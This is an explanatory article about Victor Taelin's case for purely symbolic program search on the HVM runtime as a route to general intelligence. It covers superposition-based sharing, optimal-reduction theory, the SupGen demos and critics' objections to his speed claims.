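# Victor Taelin's case for symbolic program synthesis as a path to general intelligence

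## What Taelin proposed and why

Victor Taelin, also known as Victor Maia, is a programmer and the founder of the Higher Order Company, a startup that builds programming languages and the software that runs them. Since 2024 Taelin has argued that a computer could outperform large language models, the neural networks behind services such as ChatGPT, by searching directly for programs that solve a given problem. Such a system would be purely symbolic, using explicit programs and rules with no neural network at any stage. Its speed would come from testing many candidate programs together and doing the work they share only once.

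The technology came before the plan to use it for AI. Taelin writes in *Higher-Order Company*, a history of the firm from about July 2024, that it began around 2015 with a student's search for the fastest way to run functional programs, which compute by applying functions to values. That search led to the Higher-order Virtual Machine (HVM), a series of runtimes that execute a program as an interaction net, a graph rewritten step by step by small local rules. The pitch to investors listed a blockchain network, a proof assistant and a programming language as possible directions. The company chose the language, Bend, which runs on graphics processors. The company's GitHub page, HigherOrderCO, presents HVM and Bend as groundwork for massively parallel computing. Taelin's history mentions AI mainly as unpublished side research.

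### Searching for programs

Program synthesis means automatically finding a program that meets a specification. The specification may be a handful of input-output examples or a type, which is a formal description of what goes in and what must come out. In *Program Synthesis*, Diehl gives the example of joining two lists, where the type fixes the length of the result. The synthesizer only has to find a combination of the available operations that fits the type, and it needs no concept of "joining" to do so.

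The simplest way to synthesize a program is discrete program search, which enumerates candidate programs and tests each one, without a neural network. Taelin published a small example in August 2024, in *Accelerating Discrete Program Search with SUP Nodes*. Its programs turn one string of bits into another and are built from five blocks: return the rest of the input unchanged, start again on the rest of the input, write a 0, write a 1, or look at the next bit and continue in one of two ways. One task was to find a program that reads bits in pairs and writes 10 if they differ and 01 if they match. A solution takes fifteen blocks.

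Even in this tiny language, the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with length. There are 2 programs of one block, 144 of five, 145,792 of ten and about 215 million of fifteen. At that length, each further block multiplies the count by more than four, and this factor approaches 2 + 2√2 (about 4.8) as programs get longer. Practical programs are far longer than fifteen blocks and are written in languages that offer far more than five choices at each point.

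Training a neural network avoids the enumeration. A network is a fixed formula with a huge number of adjustable numbers, and the usual training method, gradient descent, nudges each number in the direction that reduces error on the training data. This works because a small change in the numbers makes a small change in the output, so there is a slope to follow. Programs mostly lack such a slope. Swapping one block for another may change the output completely, and a program one block away from correct may fail every test.

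The two methods also use computation at different times. A neural network is trained once, in advance, and each answer afterwards takes fairly little computation. Plain search starts from nothing on every problem, but it returns an exact program that people can read and run again. In the chapter *Future of AI* of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet describes a language model as a "big parametric curve" on which a prompt picks out a location, with endless intermediate points between the things it has stored. He adds that small changes to a working prompt can ruin the result.

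### The argument

Taelin's case for search starts from a view of language models close to Chollet's. The argument below is put together from posts and forum replies between April 2024 and January 2025.

1. Language models do badly on problems unlike their training data. In an April 2024 post, which the prediction-market page *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* reproduces, Taelin wrote that GPTs (the family of models behind ChatGPT) cannot reason at all outside their training set and will never develop new science.
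2. Program search can solve unfamiliar problems, since it needs only a way to test candidates. But it costs too much. Taelin called it "dumb, exponential and computationally prohibitive", while counting it among the top approaches at the time to ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles with unfamiliar rules.
3. The candidates are "structured, redundant and highly repetitive", so testing them one at a time repeats the same computations over and over.
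4. HVM can hold many candidates in a single structure, a superposition, and do their common work once. The search stays brute force and becomes far cheaper.
5. A synthesizer of this kind that also learned, by building up a library of useful definitions, would outperform language models.

In April 2024, Taelin backed the claim about language models with a $10,000 prize. *A::B Prompting Challenge* offered the money for a prompt that would get a public GPT model to solve a symbol-rewriting puzzle in at least 90% of random 12-symbol cases. Within 48 hours, the success rate rose from about 10% to over 90%, according to Smol AI's *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*. Taelin paid the prize and called the original statement, which came with a 7-symbol example, "absolutely wrong", but still held that GPTs would never manage long symbolic reasoning.

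The lost bet does not undermine the case for more efficient program search, which would be useful whatever language models can do. But if language models can solve unfamiliar problems given the right prompt, a symbolic system would not be the only option, so it would have to use less compute or produce better solutions.

The bit-string example shows the repetition among candidates. Both expected outputs in Taelin's test begin with a 1, so every candidate that begins by writing a 0 is wrong for the same reason. An ordinary enumerator still tests and rejects each of them separately.

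To reach long programs, sharing has to slow the exponential growth of the search, so that each extra block multiplies the work by less than it did before. A fixed speedup helps little: in the bit-string language, a search that runs a thousand times faster reaches programs only four or five blocks longer in the same time. In the company history, Taelin claimed a gain that increases with problem size, "an asymptotical speedup in certain cases", for a brute-force solver of SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The argument so far does not guarantee that useful programs are among those cases.

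Taelin had not yet built the learning part when it came up on 23 January 2025 on the forum of the proof language Lean, in a discussion of his program synthesizer, SupGen. Jason Rute (2025), who had opened the thread *SupGen*, doubted that such a tool would be of much use alone, because it could not pick out the relevant theorems from a large library. Rute added that proving everything from the axioms instead can make proofs more than exponentially longer. Taelin answered that SupGen could already take a set of known definitions as context, and that he planned to beat language models by learning such a library, "which would be the 'model'", though he acknowledged that "this isn't what we have (yet)". The library would carry experience from one problem to the next, as the numbers learned in training do in a neural network.

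A library shortens programs but adds choices at every point, which can make the search larger overall. In a crude count that includes ill-formed programs, fifteen places with five choices each give about 31 billion combinations. If a library of 100 definitions cuts the solution to five places, each place has 105 choices, and there are still about 13 billion combinations. With 1,000 definitions and the same five places, there are about a quadrillion, far more than with no library. So either the library has to be small and well chosen for the problem, or the search has to rule out unsuitable definitions with almost no computation. Taelin was betting on the second approach. The whole library would sit in one superposition, and HVM would efficiently discard every branch whose types did not fit.

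Other advocates of program synthesis bring in neural networks at this point. Diehl describes DreamCoder, an earlier system that also builds up a library as it solves problems, as a step towards joining symbolic reasoning with neural learning. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, shared Taelin's view that deep learning alone would not be enough, but proposed combining it with program synthesis. Taelin's proposal differs in using no neural network, so it depends entirely on evaluating programs with little computation.

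### The memo of March 2025

By early 2025 the company had to choose a direction before its money ran out. Its seed round had closed at $5 million, then shrunk to $4 million when an investor pulled out. Taelin's memo *HOC - Thesis and Future Direction* (2 March 2025) put the remaining money at about $1 million and committed the company to symbolic AI research until the end of 2026. The reasons were partly commercial. Taelin described symbolic AI as the company's best market opportunity, in a growing field that values efficient computation.

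Taelin wanted a "purely symbolic AI architecture", a much larger goal than a faster search for small programs. It would replace gradient descent and matrix multiplication, the arithmetic on large grids of numbers that takes up most of a network's computing time, with symbolic operations that need less computation. If this worked, the company could train models as powerful as OpenAI's GPT-4 at a fraction of the cost, and perhaps sell an alternative to ChatGPT that was much cheaper to run. In the memo, Taelin proposed training models without gradient descent, which differs somewhat from his August 2024 proposal to find programs by search without training a model.

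Taelin gave two reasons for confidence. First, according to the memo, the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched GPT-4 with its V3 model, which cost $5 million to train instead of $100 million. Taelin concluded that AI development had become mainly a problem of optimization, which is the Higher Order Company's specialty. Second, Taelin said SupGen had outperformed existing program synthesizers by up to 1,000 times.

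Neither reason fully supports the goal. DeepSeek made an existing kind of neural network cheaper to train, whereas Taelin conceded in the memo that his own company was building a new framework from scratch, with significant challenges. He compared SupGen with other synthesizers, and had told Rute in January that these were ones that use no language model. Beating them is evidence that HVM suits program search, but it is little evidence about the cost of learning what GPT-4 learned from an enormous body of text, which SupGen did not attempt. The memo also names no algorithm to replace gradient descent. The research programme was a bet that such an algorithm exists and that a small team could find it in 22 months, on a fifth of DeepSeek's reported training budget.

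The company had also spent $300,000 on 256 Apple M4 processors, to run SupGen and to develop symbolic models. Taelin preferred them to graphics processors because HVM constantly matches patterns and allocates memory, which ordinary processors handle better. But Chase Norman, the developer of a similar tool called Canonical, had observed that parallel computing can speed up a search by at most the number of cores. He wrote in *Automated Math Prove Synthesizer without Deep Learning*, a thread opened by Gridiron Player (2025), that in searches this hard "constant factors are more about latency than capability". In the bit-string language, for example, 256 times the computing power allows fewer than four extra blocks. Taelin would probably have agreed that parallelism was not the main source of gain, since he had told the Lean forum that SupGen's speed came from shared computation instead.

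### Claims about general intelligence

The memo does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Taelin wrote about AGI elsewhere, at first only to say what would not lead to it. Taelin advised showing the April 2024 puzzle to anyone who asked "why GPTs will never reach AGI", and wrote on the challenge page that most people use the term to mean the ability to solve new problems.

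In *Scaling HVM towards an Optimal Theorem Prover*, an undated note that was online by June 2025, Taelin explicitly linked HVM to AGI. He argued that a program able to prove theorems competently would automate every intellectual task, since "all problems can be reduced to that of solving abstract equations". He reasoned that an efficient method must exist because humans prove theorems on very little energy, and that by the Church-Turing thesis (roughly, that a computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure) some algorithm can do the same. He thought this algorithm was probably a functional program because, he claimed, no known problem in type theory needs a neural network for its best solution. He wrote that existing provers run into exponential growth and that HVM's way of evaluating programs "could be the missing piece". He planned to use a cluster of 512 Mac Mini computers, hoping that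 scale would do for logical AI what it had done for language models.

This reasoning has two gaps. A theorem prover starts from a precise statement and a set of axioms, but discovering new physics also requires working out which statements describe the world, and that takes observation as well as proof. The human example shows that energy-efficient theorem proving is possible, but the only known device that does it is the brain, a network of neurons, so the example gives no particular support to a symbolic method. Taelin himself was more careful about the near term, and promised only "meaningful progress" towards such a prover and so towards AGI.

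In an October 2025 message on X, reproduced in the forum post *Interesting tweet*, Taelin predicted that AGI would "more likely than not" arrive in 2026. He called language models "big memorization/interpolation machines" and said they would not be enough for AGI, but he expected that a model as strong as people expected GPT-6 to be would automate so much research that AGI would follow within six months of the model's public launch. One reader of the forum post asked how a model that is bad at discovery could automate research, and another suggested that it could search published ideas and quickly write the code to test new ones. Taelin referred only to "multiple paths" converging on AGI, without mentioning HVM or program search, and expected language models to speed up the people working on those paths.

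## How superposed programs share work, and where sharing stops helping

HVM's notation puts a superposition in braces, so the third item in the list [1, 2, {3,4}, 5] is both 3 and 4. Summing the list gives {11,12}, the totals of the two ordinary lists [1, 2, 3, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 5]. Taelin points out in *Truly Optimal Evaluation with Unordered Superpositions* that HVM goes through the list only once to get both totals.

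Even here, HVM shares only part of the work. If the sum starts from the end of the list, HVM handles the 5 once, but adding the 3 and the 4 gives it two running totals, {8,9}, which become {10,11} and then {11,12}. HVM still walks the list only once, but it does every addition twice from the 3 and the 4 onward.

### Interaction nets and optimal reduction

HVM's interaction nets follow a model that Yves Lafont introduced in 1990. Every node has one main port and up to two others, and two nodes react only when a wire joins their main ports. Taelin lists the reactions in *HVM2*. Two nodes of the same kind annihilate each other, and the wires behind them connect. Two nodes of different kinds usually pass through each other, and each comes out as two copies. In an ordinary function call, the node for the function and the node for the call annihilate each other, and the argument replaces the function's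 variable.

A superposition (SUP) node holds two alternative values, and a duplication (DUP) node copies a value piece by piece. Both carry a number called a label. Taelin, in *Interaction Calculus*, gives the rules that matter for search:

- When a program applies {f, g} to an argument a, the result is {f a₀, g a₁}, where a₀ and a₁ are two copies of a. HVM makes these copies with a DUP node that has the superposition's label.
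- When a DUP node meets a function, it copies only the outer shell. Each copy gets its own variable, x₀ or x₁, and {x₀, x₁} replaces the old variable in the body. The body stays single until one of the copies needs part of it.
- When a DUP node meets a superposition with the same label, the first copy becomes the first value and the second copy becomes the second value.
- When the labels differ, both copies receive the whole superposition.

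Labels record which alternatives belong together. Adding {1,2} to {3,4} gives {4,6} if both have the same label, because 1 is then added only to 3, and 2 only to 4. If the labels differ, the choices are independent, and the result contains all four sums: 4, 5, 5 and 6.

Copying only the shell of a function can save a lot of work. *About the efficient reduction of lambda terms* (Asperti, 2017) gives an example built from "two", a function that applies another function twice. Applying "two" to the identity function produces a function with two unfinished calls. An ordinary functional language copies those calls whenever it copies the function, so a chain of n "two"s leaves 2ⁿ calls to run. A DUP node leaves them in the shared body, where they run once.

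Jean-Jacques Lévy worked out how much sharing of this kind is possible long before anyone could implement it. In Lévy's theory, function calls with the same origin form a family. Optimal reduction runs each family as a single step and skips families that the result does not need. John Lamping found the first algorithm for optimal reduction in 1990, and HVM's method closely resembles Lamping's.

### The bit-string search

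In the August 2024 post, Taelin names the five blocks of the bit-string language Ret (return the rest of the input), Rec (start again), MkO and MkI (write a 0 or a 1) and Mat. Mat reads one bit and continues with its first part if the bit is 0 and its second part if it is 1. The solution to the task of comparing bits in pairs, which Taelin calls XOR-XNOR, starts with an outer Mat for the first bit of a pair. Each of its two parts is an inner Mat for the second bit, which makes four branches:

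| Pair read | Branch | Bits written |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | MkO (MkI Rec) | 01 |
| 01 | MkI (MkO Rec) | 10 |
| 10 | MkI (MkO Rec) | 10 |
| 11 | MkO (MkI Rec) | 01 |

The first test gives the input 1001101110 and expects 1010100110. The program reads the first pair, 10, so the outer Mat takes its second branch and the inner Mat takes its first. This leads to MkI (MkO Rec), which writes 10 and starts again. The next pair, 01, leads to a different branch that also writes 10. The third pair is 10 again, so the program writes 10. The fourth, 11, leads to MkO (MkI Rec), which writes 01. The output so far is 10101001, which matches the first eight digits of the expected output.

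To find this program, Taelin builds one superposition of every program in the language. Each position superposes Ret, MkO, MkI and Mat, and the last three contain further superpositions. He includes Rec only after a Mat, since a program that restarted without reading anything would run forever. The superposition is infinite, but HVM evaluates lazily and expands a position only when the test depends on it.

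Every choice in this superposition has its own label. A program that restarts passes the same position many times and must make the same choice each time. The equal-label rule guarantees this, so a candidate that took MkI at some position on the first pair of bits takes MkI there on every later pair.

HVM then runs the superposed program on the test and compares its output with the expected output, one bit at a time. The first expected bit is 1, so every candidate that begins with MkO fails before HVM expands anything after the MkO. Of the roughly 215 million programs with fifteen blocks, about 49 million begin with MkO. One comparison rejects them all, along with every longer program that begins with MkO.

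Candidates that begin with MkI take a little longer to rule out. The second test has input 0100010100 and expected output 1001101001. Both tests' expected outputs start with 10, so a program could write those two bits without reading any input. But the third bit is 1 in the first test and 0 in the second, so any program that writes three bits before reading anything must fail one of the tests.

The biggest saving comes from programs that read two bits first, as the solution does. They have four branches, one for each pair of bits, and the pair 10 uses only one of them. If that branch begins by writing a 0, the program fails whatever the other three contain. There are 12 ways to fill a branch with three blocks, so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 ways to fill all four. If the search could settle each branch separately, it would need to consider only 4 × 12 = 48 fillings. Laziness brings HVM closer to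 48. For example, among programs that always read bits in pairs, the branch for 00 stays unexpanded throughout the first test, because its input contains no such pair.

The last stage is the collapse, which extracts an ordinary program from the superposed result. The test returns the candidate's code if it passes and nothing if it fails. According to *SupTT Spec* (Taelin, 2025), when a yes-or-no choice depends on a superposed value, HVM copies what follows using the same label, so each "yes" stays attached to the program that produced it. The collapse queues the alternatives in order of label. Labels get larger further into a program, so the collapse tries choices near the beginning first, and it stops at the first success. Taelin reported using under a million interactions (single applications of a rule) to find programs that would otherwise take trillions.

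A backtracking search without HVM can also reject a program early, at its first wrong bit, if it fills in each part of the program only when the test reaches it. Superpositions do this without special search code, and they also let the surviving candidates share work that does not depend on their differences.

### Solving equations with superpositions

The same method can run a calculation backwards. Taelin solves the binary equation X + 1 = 10010111 by making X a superposition of all bit strings. There are 2^S strings of length S, so trying them one at a time would be feasible for 8 bits, with 256 strings, but not for 64.

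Taelin stores numbers with the lowest bit first, so that bit is compared first. The target's lowest bit is 1, and adding 1 to an odd number makes its lowest bit 0, so the first comparison eliminates every odd X. Adding 1 to an even number carries nothing, so each remaining bit of X must equal the same bit of the target. After eight comparisons, only 10010110 remains. Taelin reports that the work grows with the square of S instead of doubling with each bit, and writes that any other runtime would take exponential time. This claim is too strong, since a program in a logic language such as Prolog can also work out X one bit at a time.

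The square comes from a defect that Taelin demonstrates on a simpler equation, X = 4. The 4 is written in unary, as four S marks followed by a Z for zero, and X is a superposition of every number from 0 to 4. To compare the two, HVM duplicates the 4, giving one copy to the alternative "X is zero" and one to the alternative "X is at least one". The first alternative fails at once, but the DUP node that made its copy remains, with one output unused. Each further mark adds another such node, so the remaining marks have to pass through a growing chain of nodes that each make an unneeded copy.

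Taelin drew the evaluation by hand and counted 14 wasted steps, in runs of 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the pattern continues, the waste for a number n is n(n + 3)/2 steps, or about half a million for 1,000. Asperti and colleagues had run into the problem in the 1990s with the Bologna Optimal Higher-order Machine (BOHM), an experimental optimal evaluator. They marked some DUP nodes as safe to remove. Taelin wrote that this works well in practice but not in every case, and that it depends on clean-up steps that HVM does not perform.

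Taelin's own fix is the unordered superposition, in which {x, y} and {y, x} count as the same. If it does not matter which copy goes where, a DUP node needs only one output, which can be used wherever a copy is needed. The chain then shrinks to a single shared value. Taelin notes that the language Haskell already shares data in nearly this way.

This works less well for functions. Copies of a function need separate variables, and if HVM may swap the copies, an argument given to one can end up in the other. Taelin updated the post several times as he tried to get around this problem. An early version cut the work from quadratic to linear but erased one of the two copied functions. Taelin next kept both outputs and swapped the nodes whenever that brought the needed output closer, but found that the swaps took as much work as they saved. The final version has a single output again. Each time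 a program needs the function, HVM makes a fresh copy for immediate use and keeps another for later.

With this version, HVM3, a later runtime, solved X + 12,345 = 1,000,000 in unary in about 24 million interactions. Quadratic scaling would have required hundreds of billions. Taelin wrote that the new rule for functions worked "really well" in his tests, but gave no proof that it always keeps the variables apart.

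### What an optimal step can cost

HVM took the fewest possible function-application steps in the X = 4 example, but most of its work was still wasted. Lévy's definition of "optimal" counts only those steps, not the copying and other graph work between them, which theorists have shown can be almost arbitrarily large.

In *Lower bounds on optimal evaluation*, Asperti and Mairson proved that the time needed for n optimal steps can exceed 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and so on for a tower of exponentials of any fixed height. They first showed that, after a simple rewriting, any program in the simply typed lambda calculus (a small functional language in which every function has a fixed type) finishes in a number of optimal steps roughly proportional to its length. But Richard Statman had proved that deciding whether two such programs are equivalent takes more time than any fixed tower allows. Since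 so few steps can settle such a hard question, some of them must take an enormous amount of time. The theorem covers every implementation of Lévy's idea, including any future version of HVM that carries it out in full.

Asperti later objected to reading this as proof that optimal reduction is inefficient. The steps take so much work because each one can stand for an astronomical number of ordinary function calls, which a conventional evaluator would have to run separately. On this view, sharing wastes no work, but a program that inherently needs a lot of work still needs it, and the step count doesn't show how much. Asperti also credits Lawall and Mairson's *Optimality and Inefficiency* (1996) with showing that a small shared graph can stand for a huge ordinary program. This matters for the collapse because reading out everything in a superposition takes at least as much work as writing it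 all down, so the search depends on stopping early.

The best guarantee for sharing covers a restricted class of programs. In *Is the Optimal Implementation Inefficient?*, Guerrini and Solieri (2017) studied programs simple enough to need no "bookkeeping", the part of Lamping's algorithm that tracks which copies belong together. They proved that the work needed to run these programs with sharing is at most quadratic in the work needed without it, so sharing can slow them down only to a limited degree. For programs in general, Asperti wrote that researchers conjecture a polynomial limit on the extra work of bookkeeping but have not proved one.

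HVM omits bookkeeping. Taelin estimated that including it would make HVM2 about ten times slower. Without bookkeeping, HVM2 can get some programs wrong, including one that computes 2² with numbers represented as functions, so a language built on it has to forbid certain ways of copying functions. Guerrini and Solieri's result is the closest theoretical support for HVM's approach because their evaluator also works without bookkeeping, but the result applies only to programs that meet their restrictions.

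Step counts also don't measure memory use. Asperti says memory consumption was the main difficulty with BOHM. A shared function keeps the work that earlier calls did inside it, so once a program has computed the factorial of 20, the definition of factorial has grown into a list of cases for the first 20 numbers.

### When candidates behave differently

How much sharing speeds up program search depends mainly on how much the candidates have in common. If a million candidates produce a million different outputs and none fails early, better sharing can remove repeated work, but the evaluator still has to produce every output.

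HVM does not merge all the candidates that behave the same. In the bit-string language, Mat (MkO Ret) (MkI Ret) reads a bit, writes it back and returns the rest. Ret alone gives the same result, but HVM treats the two as separate alternatives. Optimal reduction shares calls that have a common origin, and Asperti stresses that calls which merely happen to look alike do not qualify. Storing and reusing earlier results can catch some of these coincidences, but the evaluator must then be able to recognise quickly that two calculations are the same. The number of distinct behaviours among the surviving candidates therefore sets a minimum amount of work, and HVM can do much more than that.

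Both of Taelin's successful examples are favourable in this respect. The XOR-XNOR program can write two bits after every two it reads, so mistakes show up almost immediately. In X + 1, the low bits of the answer depend only on the low bits of X. A cryptographic hash function would be close to the opposite extreme, because it mixes every input bit into every output bit, and a partly chosen input therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the output will match.

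A commenter on Taelin's post proposed a test that falls between the two. The program receives a table of bits followed by the position of one entry, and must return that entry. For 011001, the table is 0110 and the position is 01, counting from zero, so the answer is 1. The correct program is not especially complicated, but each example has only one output bit, which a wrong program has an even chance of guessing. The search would have to run many wrong candidates to completion before it could reject them. Taelin called it a "very cool example" and saved it to try later.

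### Sharing and parallelism

Taelin had planned to speed up the search with parallel hardware. While writing search algorithms in Bend, he noticed what superpositions could do, and he summed up the change of plan as "why parallelize when we can share?" In the X + 1 example, sharing replaces 2^S with roughly S². For a 64-bit number, 2^S is about 18 quintillion candidates and S² is 4,096, before counting the work behind each unit.

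Parallelism speeds up a search by a fixed factor, as Chase Norman observed on Gridiron Player's thread. Taelin measured HVM2 at 400 million interactions per second on one thread of an Apple M3 Max and 74 billion on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card with 32,768 threads. That is a 185-fold speedup between two different chips, and it stays about the same however large the search becomes.

In principle a search could use both, but in August 2024 they belonged to different versions of the software. HVM2, the fast parallel runtime, evaluates everything it can as soon as it can, so it would expand the infinite superposition of programs forever. Bend did not yet have a lazy mode, so Taelin ran the bit-string search on an experimental branch of the older HVM1, which was lazy.

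## SupGen's demonstrations, the objections and what followed

On that branch, HVM found the XOR-XNOR program in 0.0085 seconds. A second search, which Taelin wrote in Haskell for comparison, took 2.8 seconds, about 330 times as long. The Haskell version puts the space of programs into one long list and tests each entry in order on the same two input-output pairs. Taelin presented both as the same brute-force enumeration. He asked readers whether he was doing something wrong and whether anyone could speed up the Haskell version without changing the algorithm.

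The two searches differ in order as well as in sharing. HVM takes up alternatives in order of their labels, while the Haskell program works diagonally, taking a few candidates from each group before going deeper into any. The Haskell program's running time therefore depends on where the solution is in the list. It probably reached the solution long before it had tried every program of the same length, since trying all of the roughly 215 million in 2.8 seconds would leave 13 nanoseconds to build and test each one.

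Haskell also stops testing a candidate at its first wrong bit, but this search can reject only one complete program at a time.

Liam Goodacre replied with a rewritten Haskell version that was a "bit of a speed up", but gave no figure. Goodacre had also noticed two faults in the original, though they probably don't explain the gap. One was in a way of combining choices that Taelin's search did not use, and Goodacre thought the other might not matter much.

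Another commenter, AHartNtkn, questioned the choice of baseline. Vandenbroucke, Schrijvers and Piessens had developed better ways to handle multiple possibilities in Haskell, which seemed to AHartNtkn to cover much of what superpositions do. Comparing HVM with those might be fairer and might show what HVM adds. A Haskell search that filled in programs lazily could match HVM's early rejections, which might shrink the 330-fold gap a lot. Any remaining gap would better measure the value of sharing.

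Taelin claims that HVM needs under a million interactions where other methods need trillions, which would be a saving of more than a millionfold. The Haskell timing suggests that the saving on this task is far smaller, since a processor core can execute only some tens of billions of instructions in 2.8 seconds.

Both files also contain four shorter tasks: flip every bit, add 1 to a binary number, write a 1 before each bit, and write one bit per pair to show whether its two bits match. Their solutions have 5, 5, 7 and 11 blocks, against 15 for XOR-XNOR, the only task for which Taelin gave times. Times for the whole set would have shown whether HVM's advantage grows with program length. If the advantage were 330-fold at both 7 and 15 blocks, HVM's time would grow as fast as Haskell's. If it were 10-fold at 7 blocks and 330-fold at 15, and Haskell's time quadrupled with each added block, HVM's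 time would increase only about 2.6-fold with each added block.

### The January 2025 demo

Taelin showed SupGen in a half-hour video in January 2025, which the user LightMachine shared on the forum Hacker News as *SupGen, an model-free program synthesizer by examples / dependent types*. SupGen takes the type of a function and some equations that the function must satisfy, such as f(2) = 4. Doubling, squaring and adding 2 all satisfy that equation, but of the three, only doubling also satisfies f(3) = 6. Judging by a chapter list that a Hacker News reader posted, Taelin showed some functions that fitted the examples but were wrong in general, and then a general addition function.

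SupGen's language has types that can depend on particular values, called dependent types. An example is the type of words with exactly two bits set to 1, which are the subject of one chapter of the video. A mathematical statement such as "reversing the list xs twice gives xs" can also be a type, and any program of that type is a proof of the statement. So a tool that enumerates programs of a given type can also find proofs. Taelin wrote on the Lean forum that SupGen had gained this ability "almost by accident".

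The proof in the video seems to concern lists of true-or-false values. Taelin apparently worked through it by induction first, proving the statement for the empty list and then showing that it holds for a list if it holds for that list without its first element. The video then shows SupGen searching for the proof, in a chapter titled "Instant Search Proof".

Two other chapter titles give times of 0.06 and 4.5 seconds. The list of titles looks machine-made and is garbled in places (one refers to the "Ruma Hypothesis"), so the times may be wrong. It is also unclear which functions SupGen found in those times, how long the functions were, or how many choices it had at each point, so we can't judge how impressive the times are.

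The video ends with the idea of using symbolic methods to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Companies train language models on this task, so it is the closest the demo came to Taelin's larger goal. A summary from the same reader, apparently also machine-made, lists symbolic next-token prediction among the things SupGen could not yet do.

### The speed claims

On 23 January, Taelin told the Lean forum that the company had tested SupGen against the best program synthesizers that work from examples, and that SupGen was "considerably faster". Rute asked whether these included LILO, which uses a language model, and Taelin said they did not. He said a paper and benchmarks would come but would take a while. Five weeks later, in the March memo, Taelin claimed a speedup of "up to 1000x" without naming the other synthesizers, the tasks or the hardware. Since "up to" gives only the best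 case, the typical advantage could be far smaller.

Rute called Taelin "a good salesman" whose posts on X were hard to evaluate, and knew of no technical report with benchmarks. Rute later noticed that Taelin had mentioned a benchmark on X, but found the half-hour video hard to skim. It was unclear whether anyone else could use SupGen. The video's summary mentions plans for a public playground, but on 1 February another forum member, Alex Meiburg, inferred from a post by Taelin that SupGen would not be open source, and assumed it would be available only as an online service.

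After the demo, the commenter who had suggested the table-lookup test in 2024 proposed a larger benchmark based on the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. SupGen would receive the first terms of a sequence as examples and pass if the function it found also gave the next ones. One proposed sequence counts the different trees (connected networks without loops) that a given number of unlabelled points can form. SupGen would get the first ten terms, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 23, 47 and 106, and would have to continue with 235, 551, 1301, 3159 and 7741.

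Hidden terms would expose functions that fit only the examples. The commenter would use only sequences whose first terms have a single continuation in the encyclopedia, and expected many tasks to be easy or moderately hard and some to be impossible. A benchmark with this range would also show how SupGen's search time grows with difficulty, which a single best ratio cannot show. Taelin replied that he had missed the comments and would "investigate and report".

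### Folds and linear programs

Taelin told the Lean forum that SupGen had "important limitations". It could repeat a step only through folds and similar forms, and it found only linear programs, which use each variable at most once.

A fold works through a number or list one item at a time and calls itself only on what is left, so it always finishes. Adding up a list fits this pattern naturally. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor fits less naturally because it repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with the smaller one and the remainder from dividing the larger by it, so a search limited to folds would have to find a more roundabout program.

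A linear program can't square a number in the obvious way, x × x, because that uses x twice. It can still copy a number by taking it apart and building two new ones as it goes, but then the search has to find the copying code too. The tree-counting task would be hard for the same reason, since the usual ways to calculate a term use earlier terms repeatedly. The commenter proposed the benchmark for a later version of SupGen that could handle non-linear functions.

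Taelin gave no reason on the forum for the restriction, but it fits the Interaction Calculus, the small language that HVM runs. Taelin wrote in a May 2025 prompt for a language model that variables in that language "can only occur up to one time". Any further use requires a DUP node, so searching only for linear programs removes the need to choose where DUP nodes go.

Barring programs from repeating variables also leaves far fewer programs to search. Suppose a program has five variables and five places to use them. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to fill the places if variables can repeat, but only 5! = 120 if they can't. SupGen's speed on linear programs is therefore weak evidence of its speed on programs in general. If the rival synthesizers were searching all programs while SupGen searched only linear ones, part of the reported 1,000-fold advantage could come from the smaller search.

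Taelin mentioned another feature missing for theorem proving, the ability to synthesize types, which he called minor and not hard to add. But mathematicians often prove a theorem by first proving another statement that they have to come up with themselves. In SupGen's language a statement is a type, so to work this way SupGen would have to search for both the statement and its proof, and there are infinitely many statements to try.

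### Finding the right theorem in a library

On the same thread, Rute argued that other symbolic provers are also poor at choosing relevant theorems, and that the solution was to add a machine-learning model to select them. With such a model, or if the user already knows which theorems to use, Rute thought SupGen "could be powerful". Abdalrhman Mohamed, who works on the prover LeanSMT, added that any automated prover will perform poorly if given too many useless theorems, though some handle them better than others.

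Rute asked whether SupGen used a discrimination tree, an index that groups theorems by the shape of their statements so that a lookup retrieves only those that might fit. Lean's own search commands use one. Taelin said SupGen had no index. Each gap in a proof is a superposition of every possible term of the required type, and he relied on HVM to discard unsuitable theorems from the superposed library. He suspected that maintaining a tree would slow the search.

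This is optimistic for a large library. Theorems that different people wrote have no common origin, so HVM can't automatically share the work of checking them. If the library is a plain superposition of 100,000 theorems, HVM has to compare at least the beginning of each one with the goal, and may have to do so again at the next gap. Taelin could avoid this by nesting the superposition so that theorems with similar statements sit together, but that would amount to building a discrimination tree.

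Types also can't rule out a theorem that fits but doesn't help. For example, the rule that a = b follows from a = c and c = b fits any equation, and the search then has to find a suitable c. Rute's proposed model would learn from past proofs when such a rule is worth trying. SupGen had nothing that did this yet.

### Canonical

Rute thought that Norman's Canonical, from Carnegie Mellon University, was the Lean project most similar to SupGen. Norman agreed that the two projects appeared to be building the same functionality. He wrote on Gridiron Player's thread that SupGen was "not currently capable of proof generation at the level of Canonical". Taelin expected SupGen to "greatly outperform" Canonical for the same reasons it had beaten other brute-force synthesizers, but asked people not to quote him until there was a paper.

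Neither Norman nor Taelin gave measurements in these exchanges. Norman was talking about what SupGen could do at the time, and Taelin about what it would do later, so both could be right. Taelin said he was concentrating on generating programs from examples before turning to proofs. A useful comparison would run both tools on the same theorems with the same library, which would require a translator between Lean and SupGen's language. Taelin acknowledged on the forum that someone would have to build the translator.

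### HVM4 and the new Bend

Taelin kept working on languages for HVM after the March 2025 memo, and later that month he published the beginnings of a "Kolmogorov Complexity minimizing language". Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and an enumerator can reach only short programs.

The language builds its types from the empty type, which has no values, and one operation, "list of". A list of items from the empty type can only be the empty list, so this new type has exactly one value. Lists of that value differ only in length, so they can represent the natural numbers. Applying the operation again gives lists of numbers. Because there are so few ways to build types, there should be fewer options to search at each step, though the programs may get longer.

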